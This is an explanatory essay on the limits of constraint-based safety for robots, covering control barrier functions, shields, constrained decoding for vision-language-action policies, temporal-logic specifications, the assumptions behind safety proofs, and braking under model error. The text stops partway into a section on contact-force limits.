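# The limits of constraint-based safety for robots: rule models, interfaces and specifications

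## How are explicit safety rules built into a robot's control?

In constraint-based safety, engineers write conditions on a robot's behaviour, such as "keep the gripper at least 10 cm from any person", and a program enforces them while the robot runs. Control engineers have been developing such programs for about two decades. These programs matter more now because neural networks control the movements of many robots, and nobody can tell from a network's weights how the robot will move in an unfamiliar kitchen.

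A robot's *policy* is the program that chooses its next action from what its sensors report. A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA in November 2026 and described it as the company's most capable. VLAs learn from recorded examples, which gives no guarantee about any particular movement. *Constraint injection* is an attempt to add a guarantee from outside the policy, using explicit rules that restrict or correct its proposed actions before the robot executes them.

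### From instruction to movement

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to carry an open cup of water to the far side of a table. A laptop is in the way, and a person is sitting next to it.

A planner, often a language model, splits the instruction into steps, such as grasping the cup, carrying it across and setting it down. (Some systems skip this stage and give the whole instruction to the policy.) The policy uses the current step and the latest camera images to produce an action. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each action specifies how fast and in which direction the hand should move, how fast it should rotate, and what the gripper should do. Other policies output target angles for the joints, and many output a short sequence of actions at once, known as an action chunk. The policy in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) outputs ten joint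 targets per prediction, about a third of a second of motion at its intended rate of 30 actions a second.

A low-level motor controller then receives the targets and works out how hard each motor should push. For a table-wiping task, *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) uses a controller that computes each joint's torque from the gap between its target and actual position and from its current speed. The motors move the cup, the water sloshes, and the next camera image starts the cycle again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Physical AI*, that these physical effects determine whether a task succeeds, however plausible the action sequence looked. The parts of the loop also run at different speeds. One humanoid described in *Physical AI* updates its estimate of its own body 500 times a second, while its policy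 sets new joint targets 50 times a second.

Engineers can place a rule on the plan, on the policy's choice among possible actions, or on the command the policy outputs. They call each of these places an *interface*.

### The cup rules in words and in symbols

The cup and laptop example comes from an experiment in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which a robot arm carried various objects over a cluttered table under rules that depended on the object. When the arm holds a cup of water, it must not pass above the laptop, must approach it slowly, and must keep the cup upright. When it holds a dry sponge, it only has to avoid collisions. With a person at the table, the 10 cm rule would also apply.

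An enforcing program needs these sentences in a form it can compute. Let d be the distance in metres from the gripper to the nearest part of the person. The 10 cm rule becomes

h = d − 0.10 ≥ 0

The states where h is zero or more form the *safe set*. At 30 cm from the person h is 0.20, at the boundary it is zero, and closer than that it is negative. The laptop rule takes more work because the forbidden region is the empty air above the laptop. Brunke and colleagues took the laptop's three-dimensional outline from depth cameras, stretched it upwards beyond the arm's reach, and enclosed the result in a smooth mathematical surface. Their h is positive outside that surface and negative inside it.

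Inequalities of this kind describe one moment. For order and time, engineers use *temporal logic*, which adds a few operators to ordinary true-or-false statements. In *linear temporal logic* (LTL), G means "always", F means "eventually", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". The laptop rule in LTL is

G (holding_cup → not above_laptop)

A rule can require that, at every step, the cup is not above the laptop if the gripper is holding it. The formula "upright U on_table" requires the cup to stay upright until it stands on the table, and to get there eventually.

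*Signal temporal logic* (STL) works on measured quantities and puts time limits on the operators. "For the next 30 seconds, stay more than 10 cm from the person" becomes G[0,30] (d > 0.10), where d is the distance in meters. Replacing G with F would require the robot to be more than 10 cm away only at some moment within the 30 seconds. STL also gives a score, called robustness, for the margin by which a movement satisfies or breaks the rule. For an "always" rule, the score is the lowest margin over the time window. If the gripper's closest approach is 13 cm, the robustness is +0.03, and if it is 8 cm, the robustness is −0.02.

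A robot's *specification* is the formal statement of what it must or must not do. A program must link a symbol such as above_laptop to a particular laptop at particular coordinates before the robot can use it to control its motors. This step is called *grounding*.

### Checking the plan or the program

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, points out that a rule can act only on what the robot's software exposes. A planner exposes steps or lines of code.

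In the cup example, the plan might be to grasp the cup, tilt it to check the water level, carry it to the far side and place it. A plan checker stores the rules as conditions on steps. It may convert an LTL rule into an automaton, a state machine that records how much of the rule the plan has met so far, and run the plan through it step by step. The tilt breaks the upright rule and puts the automaton in a rejecting state. The checker can then refuse the plan, or report the violation to the language model and request a repair. If the planner writes code, a checker can verify that each line uses only functions the robot has. It can also test assertions about the current state, such as that the gripper is holding something before the program calls a carry function.

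A rule can also be applied while the language model is still writing the plan. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) does this with constrained decoding, which limits the words a model may produce next. It represents the constraint as an automaton and estimates, for each possible continuation, whether the plan can still end in an accepting state. On a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with Meta-Ctrl outscored every model on the leaderboard, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3 eight times its size. Those are older models, and the scores measure whether the plans work, so they provide little evidence about harm.

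The plan checker has access to names and logical facts. It can delete the tilt from the plan, or put "move laptop aside" before "carry cup". But "carry cup to far side" passes the check whether the hand goes around the laptop or straight over it.

### Masking action tokens

Some robot policies produce movements much as a language model produces text. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), the RT series and OpenVLA turn actions into discrete tokens, whereas the π series uses a diffusion-based process to generate continuous motion. When actions are tokens, a safety rule can be applied to the possible tokens before the policy picks one.

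*Constrained Decoding for Robotics Foundation Models* (2025) introduced a method of this kind called SafeDec. At each step the policy gives every candidate action a score, called a logit, and a standard formula (softmax) turns the scores into probabilities. Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, in *SafeDec*, a later presentation of the same work, list what happens in between:

1. Read the logits from the policy.
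2. Use a simple model of the robot's motion to predict the state each action would lead to.
3. Check each predicted state against the STL rule.

Hard constrained decoding assigns a logit of minus infinity to any action whose predicted state breaks the rule, so the action's probability is exactly zero. Robustness constrained decoding instead computes each predicted state's robustness ρ and adds β·exp(α·ρ) to the action's logit, where the engineer chooses α and β. This raises the logits of safer actions more than those of riskier ones, but doesn't rule out any action.

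As an invented example, suppose the arm can go forward over the laptop's keyboard, left around it, or back, with logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Unconstrained, it goes forward 63% of the time. Hard masking removes that option and leaves left at 62% and back at 38%, in the same proportion to each other as before. If the three options have robustness scores of −0.05, +0.05 and +0.10, with α at 10 and β at 1, the softer method reduces forward to 26%. The cup then crosses the laptop less often, but it can still cross.

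The tests used simulated robots driving through houses to find objects. They covered three policies (SPOC, Flare and PoliFormer) and two rules, staying out of forbidden one-metre-square zones and staying inside permitted rooms. The comparison included a plain filter that substitutes a turn on the spot whenever the policy picks an action that would break the rule. For the forbidden zones, each cell below gives the percentage of runs that kept the rule, then the percentage that completed the task.

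| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 72.0 / 82.5 | 75.5 / 82.0 | 77.0 / 82.5 |
| Filter with default turn | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 78.5 | 100 / 75.5 |
| Hard decoding | 100 / 72.5 | 100 / 81.0 | 100 / 78.5 |
| Robustness decoding | 93.0 / 76.0 | 83.0 / 82.5 | 87.5 / 83.5 |

Hard decoding satisfied both rules in every run, and across the two rules it lowered task success by 1 to 13.5 percentage points. Its task success was still 0.5 to 5 points higher than the plain filter's, presumably because it falls back on the policy's next-ranked action, while the filter falls back on a default manoeuvre. Soft decoding looks better on task success but much worse as protection. With it, Flare still entered a forbidden zone in 17% of runs, compared with 24.5% with no rule. That rate may be acceptable for a preference about where a robot drives, but it would not be for the 10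 cm rule.

SafeDec predicts only one step ahead. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) points out that this suits only "always" rules, where the next state alone is enough to detect a violation. No single step breaks a rule like "reach a charger within 60 steps", but the robot can end up too far from the charger to reach it in time. For each candidate action, the paper's method simulates what would happen if a second policy, built only to satisfy the rule, took over afterwards. An action gets zero probability if even that policy would fail, and the remaining actions keep their relative odds.

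### Shields

A *shield* also looks more than one step ahead, but the heavy computation happens before the robot starts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a game from a temporal-logic rule and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of how the surroundings can behave. The environment makes any move the abstraction permits, the robot responds with an action, and the robot loses if the rule is ever broken. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the robot can guarantee that it never loses. The shield allows exactly those actions that keep the robot in that set whatever the environment does next.

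The worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The finished shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres, although nobody wrote that limit as a rule. At 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100, too late for the controller to close the valve and prevent an overflow.

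For the cup, an engineer might divide the table into squares and assume that a person's hand crosses at most one square per step. If a hand were approaching, the resulting shield would stop the arm from carrying the cup into a corner between the laptop and the table's edge, even though the 10 cm gap would not be at risk until several steps later. A check on the next state alone would let the arm enter the corner.

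Alshiekh and colleagues describe two positions for the shield. A *preemptive* shield sits before the policy and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, so the policy must be able to accept such a list. SafeDec's hard mask works in much the same way, but looks only one step ahead and computes nothing in advance. A *post-posed* shield sits after the policy, passes safe choices through and replaces unsafe ones, if possible with the next action on a ranking that the policy supplies. The policy can already be trained and frozen, and it needs no information about the shield. But a policy that learns behind a post-posed shield may never stop proposing unsafe actions, because the shield has always replaced them before they had consequences. The shield therefore has to stay on after training ends.

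### Projecting a command onto the nearest allowed one

Hand velocities and joint speeds are continuous, so a rule can't work by removing unsafe options from a list. The usual tool is a *safety filter*, which *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) defines as an operator that takes the current state and the policy's proposed action and returns an action that meets the safety requirements with as little change as possible. The action the policy would have taken without the rule is called the *nominal action*.

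The filter needs to know which velocities are acceptable now if h is to stay at zero or above later. A *control barrier function* (CBF) supplies the answer. It is a function such as h = d − 0.10, together with a limit on how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when h does (it is unrelated to SafeDec's α). Suppose the person sits still and α(h) is 2h per second. At 30 cm from the person, h is 0.20 and the gripper may approach at up to 40 cm a second. At 15 cm the limit is 10 cm a second, and at 10 cm it is zero. Under these assumptions, the gripper can come right up to the boundary but not cross it.

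At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem, a quadratic programme, to find the command closest to the nominal command among those that satisfy the limit. If the policy's nominal command is 25 cm a second towards the person and 10 cm a second sideways while the gripper is 15 cm away, the filter cuts the speed towards the person to 10 cm a second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the nominal command already satisfies the limit, the filter doesn't change it.

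Hu and colleagues put such a filter, named AEGIS, behind an existing VLA, which needs no retraining. A vision-language model first names the most critical obstacle in the scene, such as "red milk carton". An object detector finds it in the image, depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points, and the program fits one ellipsoid around the points and another around the robot's hand. The barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids. Their proof that the hand will not hit the obstacle assumes, among other things, that all the earlier stages worked correctly.

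Brunke and colleagues worked with joint velocities and ran their filter 45 times a second. A language model supplied the relations to forbid. For a cup and a laptop, it returned "above" as an unsafe position, "caution" as the manner of approach and "constrained rotation" for the hand. Caution meant a flatter α, so the arm had to slow down sooner. They deliberately weakened the upright rule from a hard limit to a cost on rotating, because a hard limit made it more likely that the optimisation would have no solution.

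People then steered the arm by remote control around a laptop and some books, five times for each condition. With the cup in the gripper and no filter, the arm broke at least one rule in 59.4% of time steps. A conventional filter that only prevented collisions reduced this to 41.9%, and the full set of rules reduced it to zero. The extra rules are needed because a collision filter still lets the arm carry a cup over a keyboard. These figures measure breaches of the written formulas, so the zero does not by itself show that nothing spilled.

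The filter deals with one moment at a time, so if the laptop blocks the direct path, the nearest safe command may hold the cup at the laptop's edge, step after step. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds a preference for commands that lead around the obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* notes that corrections also push the robot into situations that its training demonstrations never covered, where its policy's next proposal may be worse.

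### Three bounds on the protection

Kim and colleagues judge the safety provided by constraint injection to be "strictly bounded" by the accuracy of the modelled rules, the system's interface, and the quality of the specification. Their survey does not prove this, so it needs to be checked against what happens to real filters and robots.

The first bound is the *rule model*, the assumptions a rule makes about how the robot moves, how its surroundings behave and which facts hold. If the camera misplaces the laptop by 5 cm, the robot can satisfy the formula and still drip water on the keys. The second bound is the interface. A rule protects only against movements it can inspect and change, so a limit on the gripper's velocity does not stop the elbow from swinging into the person. The third is the specification, which has to describe the harm itself. The rule "never above the laptop" still lets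 the arm set the cup down right beside the laptop, where the person's sleeve will knock it over.

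## What does a proof of safety promise, and on what conditions?

Some safety filters come with a mathematical proof of safety. The proof takes the rule model, the interface and the specification as given, so the three bounds still apply. The central argument behind control barrier functions is only a few lines long, and it shows where each assumption enters.

### Why a robot that starts safe stays safe

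Control engineers write a robot's motion as

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, and ẋ is its rate of change. The command u comes from the policy or the filter. The drift, f(x), is how the state changes when the command is zero, and g(x) is how strongly each part of the command affects the state. A heavy arm that keeps coasting after its motors cut out has drift, but an arm that moves only while it receives a velocity command does not.

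The safe states are again those with h(x) ≥ 0. Since h depends on the state alone, the chain rule gives its rate of change:

ḣ = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u)

The gradient ∇h lists how much h changes with each number in the state. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, call h a CBF if, at every state in a region that contains the safe set, the robot has at least one available command that keeps to the limit on how fast h may fall:

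ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The simplest α(h) is a positive constant times h. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses this form for its filter. If α now denotes that constant, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ −αh.

Suppose the filter enforces this at every moment. Multiply h by e^(αt), which is always positive, and differentiate:

d/dt [h·e^(αt)] = (ḣ + αh)·e^(αt) ≥ 0

The bracket can't be negative, because the condition says that ḣ + αh ≥ 0. So h·e^(αt) never drops below its starting value h(0), and dividing by e^(αt) gives

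h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt)

If h(0) is zero or more, the right-hand side is never negative, so h(t) is never negative either. Engineers call such a safe set *forward invariant* because a robot that starts inside it stays inside.

Suppose the gripper moves in a straight line towards the seated person, with h = d − 0.10 and α at 2 per second as before. The command u is the rate at which the distance d grows, so the filter requires u ≥ −2h. A faulty policy starts 40 cm away and always commands 50 cm a second towards the person. At 40 cm the filter permits up to 60 cm a second, so it changes nothing. A tenth of a second later the gripper is at 35 cm, where the limit is exactly 50 cm a second, and the filter begins to slow it down. The gripper is 19.2 cm away after half a second of slowing, 13.4 cm after one second, and 10.5 cm after two, when it is moving at less than a centimetre a second. It never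 reaches 10 cm, even though the policy keeps commanding 50 cm a second.

The same inequality is useful when h starts out negative. If a bump has pushed the gripper to 8 cm, h is −0.02, and one second later the gripper must be within 3 mm of the boundary. Ames and colleagues consider this important in practice, since noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of its safe set. (It works only if the robot can still satisfy the condition out there.)

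In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system without commands stays in a set exactly when h is not falling anywhere on the set's boundary. Some later versions for controlled systems also required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere inside the set, which would stop the gripper from ever moving closer to the person. The CBF condition lets h fall inside the set, but limits how fast it can fall more tightly near the boundary. Ames and colleagues also prove a converse, that h satisfies the CBF condition on the safe set if the set is closed and bounded, its boundary is regular, and some controller can keep the robot inside. Among sets with such boundaries, the condition therefore rules out none that a controller could protect.

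### The shield's version

A shield provides the corresponding guarantee for a world of discrete steps by blocking any action after which the modelled environment could force a violation.

Alshiekh and colleagues build a game from the rule and the abstraction. To solve it, a program starts with all the states in which the rule is still intact. It deletes any state where the environment can make a move that leaves the robot no reply that stays within the set. Deleting a state can make others fail the same test, so the program repeats the process until there are no more states to delete. The remaining states form the *winning region*.

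The proof is by induction. The robot starts in the region, and whatever the environment does, at least one action keeps the robot there. The shield allows only such actions, so the robot stays in the region. No state in the region breaks the rule, so the rule holds at every step. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, that action would carry a non-zero chance of a later violation whatever the robot did afterwards.

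The proof guarantees safety only if the real system behaves as modelled. The game for the hot-water tank has 602 states, including a "paradise state" in which the robot has won for good. The game moves there when the observed water level contradicts the abstraction, for example because a worn valve lets in 3 litres a second when the abstraction allows at most 2. The shield then permits every action, and the tank can overflow without contradicting the theorem. This is a reasonable way to build a shield, since no shield can be correct for every possible tank, but an operator who has heard only that the controller is "provably safe" would not expect it.

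### Why a limit on position is not enough

The gripper example contains a convenient fiction, which is that the arm takes up any commanded speed at once, including zero. Real arms have mass. Let the command now be an acceleration, with a maximum braking rate a_max of 2 metres per second squared, and let v be the speed at which the gripper approaches the person. Then

ḣ = −v

The command has vanished from the equation. No choice of acceleration changes ḣ at this instant, so the filter has nothing to adjust.

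Suppose the gripper is 20 cm from the person and approaching at 1 metre a second. It satisfies the 10 cm rule with 10 cm to spare, but even at full braking it needs 25 cm to stop. If it starts braking now, it still crosses the 10 cm line at 77 cm a second and hits the person at 45 cm a second. *Physical AI* makes the general point that a robot can be within its position limit but already moving too fast to stop before crossing it.

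The repair is to count the braking distance. Braking from speed v takes v/a_max seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the gripper covers v²/(2a_max) before it stops. It can stop in time exactly when

d − 0.10 ≥ v²/(2a_max)

or, solved for the speed, when v ≤ √(2a_max(d − 0.10)). At 20 cm this caps the approach at 63 cm a second, and the gripper may travel at 1 metre a second only while it is at least 35 cm away.

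The condition also supplies a better barrier function:

h_b = d − 0.10 − v²/(2a_max)

Its rate of change is −v − v·v̇/a_max. Under full braking v̇ equals −a_max, the two terms cancel, and ḣ_b is zero. Zero satisfies ḣ_b ≥ −αh_b wherever h_b ≥ 0, so inside the new safe set the robot always has at least one acceptable command, namely to brake as hard as it can. The earlier proof now applies to h_b, and h_b ≥ 0 guarantees that d is at least 10 cm. (While the gripper is moving away from the person, the braking term drops out.)

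Ames and colleagues describe a general recipe that includes this as a special case. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, simulates it from each state, and defines h as the smallest margin that occurs along the way. If the manoeuvre is full braking, the recipe gives h_b. When the simulation has no closed-form solution, the filter also has to approximate the gradient of its result numerically, which takes more computation as the number of state variables grows.

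*Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a tutorial on how engineers misuse CBFs, simulates a disc-shaped robot crossing a square 10 metres on a side with ten round obstacles, in 100 random trials per setting. When the robot had inertia, a filter that checked only its predicted position two time steps ahead let it collide in 87% to 93% of trials. A barrier filter that took speed into account had no collisions at any of five speed limits when its gains (the constants that serve as α) were 1 or 2. With gains of 5 and a speed limit of 3 metres a second, the same filter collided in 82% of trials. High gains let the robot approach obstacles quickly and brake late, which required more force than its motors could deliver.

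A CBF filter guarantees safety only if its CBF is valid. Kim calls any smooth function a *candidate* CBF if it is non-negative only in states that look safe. It is *valid* if someone has also shown that, in every state where the function is non-negative, an acceptable command exists within the robot's real motor limits. The function d − 0.10 is valid for a gripper that can stop instantly, but only a candidate for one with mass.

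Kim ran the same comparison on two robots modelled without inertia, one of them a three-joint arm that follows joint-velocity commands perfectly. The crude position check and the barrier filter both had zero collisions in every trial. With fixed obstacles, such a robot can always stay safe by standing still. A collision-free demonstration on this kind of model is therefore weak evidence that a theorem for general dynamics contributed to the result. This caution applies to the filters of Brunke and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues, which both correct velocities. If the person moves, standing still is no longer always safe, because h can fall while the arm is stationary. The engineer then has to assume a top speed for the person and check that the arm can retreat fast enough.

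### The assumptions, one by one

Theorems of this family rest on six assumptions.

- The equations describe the real robot. The filter computes ḣ from f and g, and an arm that brakes at half the assumed rate needs twice the distance.
- The filter has the exact state. If the camera places the person 5 cm too far away, the filter enforces a 5 cm rule.
- The robot starts safe. The bound begins at h(0), and from a negative start it promises only a gradual return.
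- At every step the filter's optimisation problem has a solution. The proof needs the inequality at every moment, and a filter without a solution has no command to send.
- The filter acts continuously. A real one acts at intervals, and the robot carries out the last command in between.
- The rule is correct. The proof ends at h ≥ 0, and only the person who wrote h can connect that to nobody getting hurt.

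The assumption that the filter acts continuously matters more than it may seem. In the earlier example, the gripper is 35 cm from the person and the filter permits a speed of 50 cm a second. If the robot holds that speed for 0.6 seconds before the next check, it travels 30 cm and ends up 5 cm from the person, even though the command satisfied the constraint when the filter approved it. At 60 checks a second, it travels less than a centimetre between checks. *Physical AI* warns that continuous-time guarantees do not automatically extend to sampled or delayed execution.

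The function h must also be smooth, and the filter's commands must not jump when the state barely changes. Distance to the nearest part of the person is not smooth, because it has a kink wherever the nearest part switches from the hand to the elbow. Hu and colleagues avoid such kinks by fitting ellipsoids around the robot's hand and the obstacle, though these outline the shapes less accurately.

The theorem also assumes that u, the equation's single control input, represents everything that can move the robot on purpose. If another program can send the motors commands that u does not include, the theorem does not apply to the actual robot.

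Kim's main complaint is that authors often assume these conditions when they should check them. If they assume that a safe command always exists, they prove only that a robot is safe if something keeps it safe. Kim illustrates the absurdity with a robot that has ordinary motors and is right at a wall, moving towards it at the speed of light, yet counts as safe under the usual assumption.

In one test, a simulated robot without inertia drove among 20 moving obstacles for 500 episodes. Its learned policy collided in 19.4% of them. Adding a CBF filter cut this to 10.8%, a large improvement, but forward invariance would have meant no collisions. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to the filter acting only ten times a second and to constraints from several obstacles, which can conflict when the robot's speed is limited.

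### A paper that states its assumptions

In *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) place a safety layer called ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) behind existing policies, including the VLA π0. They are more open than most about their assumptions, stating two before they make any claim.

The proof assumes that the safety layer has access to the robot's state and to a model of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. It also assumes that the safety conditions are continuously differentiable functions that the engineer knows as explicit formulas.

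ATACOM obtains its guarantee differently from a CBF filter. For each constraint it adds a *slack variable*, which measures the room left before the limit. The points where the constraint and its slack sum to zero form a surface, and the layer changes the policy's action so that the robot moves along it. The maximum rate at which the slack can shrink falls to zero as the slack does. This gives an exponential bound of the same kind as h(0)·e^(−αt), so the slack never reaches zero in finite time. A separate correction term pulls the robot back if something has pushed it over a limit.

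Tölle and colleagues tested the layer on a real arm that picked up fruit and balls and put them in a box. π0 often hit the table or knocked over obstacles without the layer. Every run with the layer was safe, and the average time for a successful run rose from 23 to 25 seconds. The policy issued actions 15 times a second and the layer corrected them 60 times a second, because the robot's state changes faster than a large network can respond.

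Tölle and colleagues admit that their assumption about the robot's model looks restrictive, but reply that most current tasks need only a kinematic model, which describes positions and speeds and leaves out mass and force. That is a fair defence for slow picking and placing, though Kim's crude position check did just as well in that setting. The assumption that the constraints are known held because the researchers drew the bounding boxes around the objects themselves, so that the boxes would be reliable in every run. The paper's stated key limitation is that nobody may be able to specify all the constraints beforehand in open-ended tasks.

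The full theorem in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) has five conditions. The states of interest must form a bounded region that the system does not leave, the constraints must be differentiable, and at least one safe state must exist. Constraints at their limits must also be independent of one another, which means that a seven-joint arm can have at most seven of them at their limits at once. Finally, at every state in the region, some available command must solve the layer's equation. Liu and colleagues note that the independence condition does not guarantee this when the motors have limits, so whoever installs the layer has to verify it for the robot in question.

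The two papers also differ on what happens when something disturbs the robot. Tölle and colleagues write that "safety is achieved even under disturbances", whereas Liu and colleagues prove that bounded disturbances produce bounded violations. A small violation is harmless when a joint limit has some spare travel behind it, but if a gripper is holding a knife near someone's hand, a violation of a few centimetres may injure them.

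### Obeying the rule and avoiding harm

All these theorems conclude that the robot obeys the formula. A robot can obey it and still hurt someone, or break it without hurting anyone. For example, a gripper can stay the required 10 cm from a person while the 15 cm blade it is holding cuts them, because d is measured from the gripper, not the blade. It can also break the rule harmlessly by coming within 9 cm to hand over a towel.

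Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, make the same distinction for systems that talk with people, such as an assistant for autism therapy at home. They borrow runtime enforcement from robotics and treat specifying constraints and satisfying them as separate problems. They also describe a trade-off between how much a guardrail covers and how strongly it enforces its constraints. A proof about d − 0.10 offers about the strongest enforcement possible, but it covers only one distance.

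Temporal logic has the same gap. A program can verify exactly that a plan satisfies G (holding_cup → not above_laptop), but as *Physical AI* points out, this doesn't guarantee that the symbols correspond to the right things in the room. If the robot has taken a closed laptop for a book, above_laptop stays false while the cup passes over it. (RoboGuard, a checker for language-model plans, depends on accurate scene descriptions in the same way.)

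### Adding up the ways to fail

The conditions can be turned into a rough calculation. For a single task, let M be the event that the rule model is wrong in a way that matters, I the event that a harmful movement gets past the interface, and S the event that the specification does not cover the harm. M has to include wrong dynamics, wrong measurements, an unsafe start, a filter problem without a solution and a command that arrives late. If none of the three events occurs, the theorem applies to everything the robot does and the rule covers the harm, so no harm occurs. Harm therefore requires at least one of them:

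P(harm) ≤ P(M) + P(I) + P(S)

This is a *union bound*. For any two events, the probability that at least one happens is the sum of their probabilities minus the probability that both happen, so the sum alone is never too low. The bound holds even if the events aren't independent, which helps here because one badly calibrated camera could cause several failures at once.

In an invented example, the rule model fails in 10 of 10,000 tasks, the interface in 5 and the specification in 20. At most 35 of the 10,000 tasks, or 0.35%, then end in harm. The true figure may be much lower, because the failures can overlap and many of them harm nobody. If better cameras and a better model of the arm cut the rule model's failures from 10 to 1, the bound falls only from 35 to 26, because most of it comes from the specification.

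The proof supplies none of these numbers. It shows that the probability of breaking the rule is zero *if* the assumptions hold. The overall probability of breaking it is then

P(assumptions fail) × P(rule broken, given that they fail)

and the proof contains neither factor. No amount of algebra about h reveals how often a camera misplaces a person.

Those figures have to be measured, and confirming a low failure rate takes many trials. *Physical AI* gives the standard result that after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/n. After 50 such trials, it could be as high as 5.8%. To support the invented rate of 10 in 10,000 for the rule model, a team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, and about 6,000 for the interface's 5 in 10,000. Both results would hold only for conditions like those in the tests. According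 to Kim, robot demonstrations typically rely on between 10 and 100 trials. Even after 100 trials without a failure, the rate could be as high as about 3%, 30 times the figure assumed here for the rule model.

The specification term is harder still, because a test scored by the rule can't find a gap in the rule. A log of h from the run with the knife would show no violation. Someone has to watch for the injury itself, or for water on the keyboard, and record it whether or not the formula was true at the time.

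The benefit of the proof is that the sum has no term for the policy. The derivation does not use the nominal action, so the bound on h holds for a well-trained VLA, a badly trained one or a random-number generator. A company can retrain its network without redoing the proof, but it may have to measure P(M) again, because a new policy can take the robot to places where its model of the world is less accurate.

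## What happens when the robot moves differently from its model?

A safety filter uses equations for how the robot moves to compute how fast it may go. But real robots slip on wet floors, carry loads that nobody entered in the software, and start braking a moment after the command arrives. Some of these errors reduce the robot's clearance by a few centimetres, which an engineer can calculate in advance. Others become apparent only when the robot has to stop and there is no room left to correct them.

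### A push that the equations leave out

Take the gripper and the seated person again, with h = d − 0.10 and a filter that requires u ≥ −αh. Suppose the arm stands on a wheeled base that creeps towards the person, and the filter's equations have no term for the creep. The true rate of change of h is now u plus a disturbance. If the disturbance is never larger than δ metres a second, then

ḣ ≥ −αh − δ

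Let q = h + δ/α. Since δ/α is constant, q changes at the same rate as h, and the inequality becomes q̇ ≥ −αq. That is the condition from the invariance proof, so q never becomes negative if it starts at zero or above. In terms of h,

h(t) ≥ −δ/α

The robot can intrude on the safe distance by at most δ/α. If α is 2 per second and the creep δ is 4 cm a second, the maximum intrusion is 2 cm. With a safe distance of 10 cm, the gripper is then 8 cm from the person, and the filter commands a retreat of 4 cm a second, which cancels the creep. If the base rolls at 20 cm a second, the retreat cancels the motion only at an intrusion of 10 cm, when the gripper is touching the person.

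Raising α to 5 would cut the 2 cm intrusion to 8 mm, but a high α brings back the late braking that made Kim's simulated robots collide.

The kind of error matters as well as its size. If the arm moves 20% faster than commanded, this filter still keeps the gripper 10 cm away, because the permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary and the error falls with it. Creep takes the gripper closer than 10 cm because it continues at the boundary. An error in braking strength is worse, because a robot needs its full braking force when it has the least room to stop.

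### Brakes half as strong as the model's

Suppose a wheeled robot drives at 1.5 m/s towards a line 0.6 m ahead that it must not cross. Its brakes respond 0.1 s after the command, and in its model they then slow it at 3 m/s². The model predicts that the robot will travel 0.15 m before the brakes respond and v²/(2a) = 0.375 m while braking, so it will stop after 0.525 m, which is 0.075 m short of the line.

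If the brakes can only slow the robot at 1.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 0.75 m and the robot needs 0.90 m in total to stop. It crosses the line at 0.95 m/s and stops 0.30 m past it. The robot's motion may match the model until it brakes, so a record of smooth driving would not have revealed the problem.

It takes nothing exotic to halve a robot's braking:

- A heavy load does it if the motors set the limit, because the same force then has to slow twice the mass.
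- On a level floor where the tyres set the limit, a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared needs a friction coefficient of about 0.31. On a wet patch where the coefficient is 0.15, the robot gets half of that.
- A downhill slope of 9 degrees takes away about 1.5 metres per second squared by gravity alone.

Delay adds stopping distance in proportion to speed. At 1.5 metres a second, every extra tenth of a second adds 15 cm, however good the brakes are. If the robot is holding a command to accelerate between updates, it will be both closer to the obstacle and moving faster when it can next brake.

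Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, begin with a train controller that handles this correctly. The train chooses between braking at rate B and accelerating at rate A, and it may have to keep to its choice for up to T seconds. It may accelerate only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ distance left

The first two terms are the distance the train covers during the update interval, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. For the wheeled robot, suppose A is 1 m/s² and B is 3 m/s², ignoring the separate brake delay. With updates every 0.1 seconds, the left-hand side is 0.58 m, which is within the 0.60 m available, so the robot may accelerate, but with updates every 0.2 seconds it rises to 0.80 m and the robot may not. A filter that compared only the current braking distance of 0.375 m with the available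 distance would let the robot accelerate in both cases, and with updates every 0.2 seconds the robot would overshoot by 0.20 m.

### When the rule permits contact

Many factory robots work within reach of people, where an occasional bump is hard to rule out, so engineers limit its force. They usually convert a permitted force into a speed limit with a formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016.

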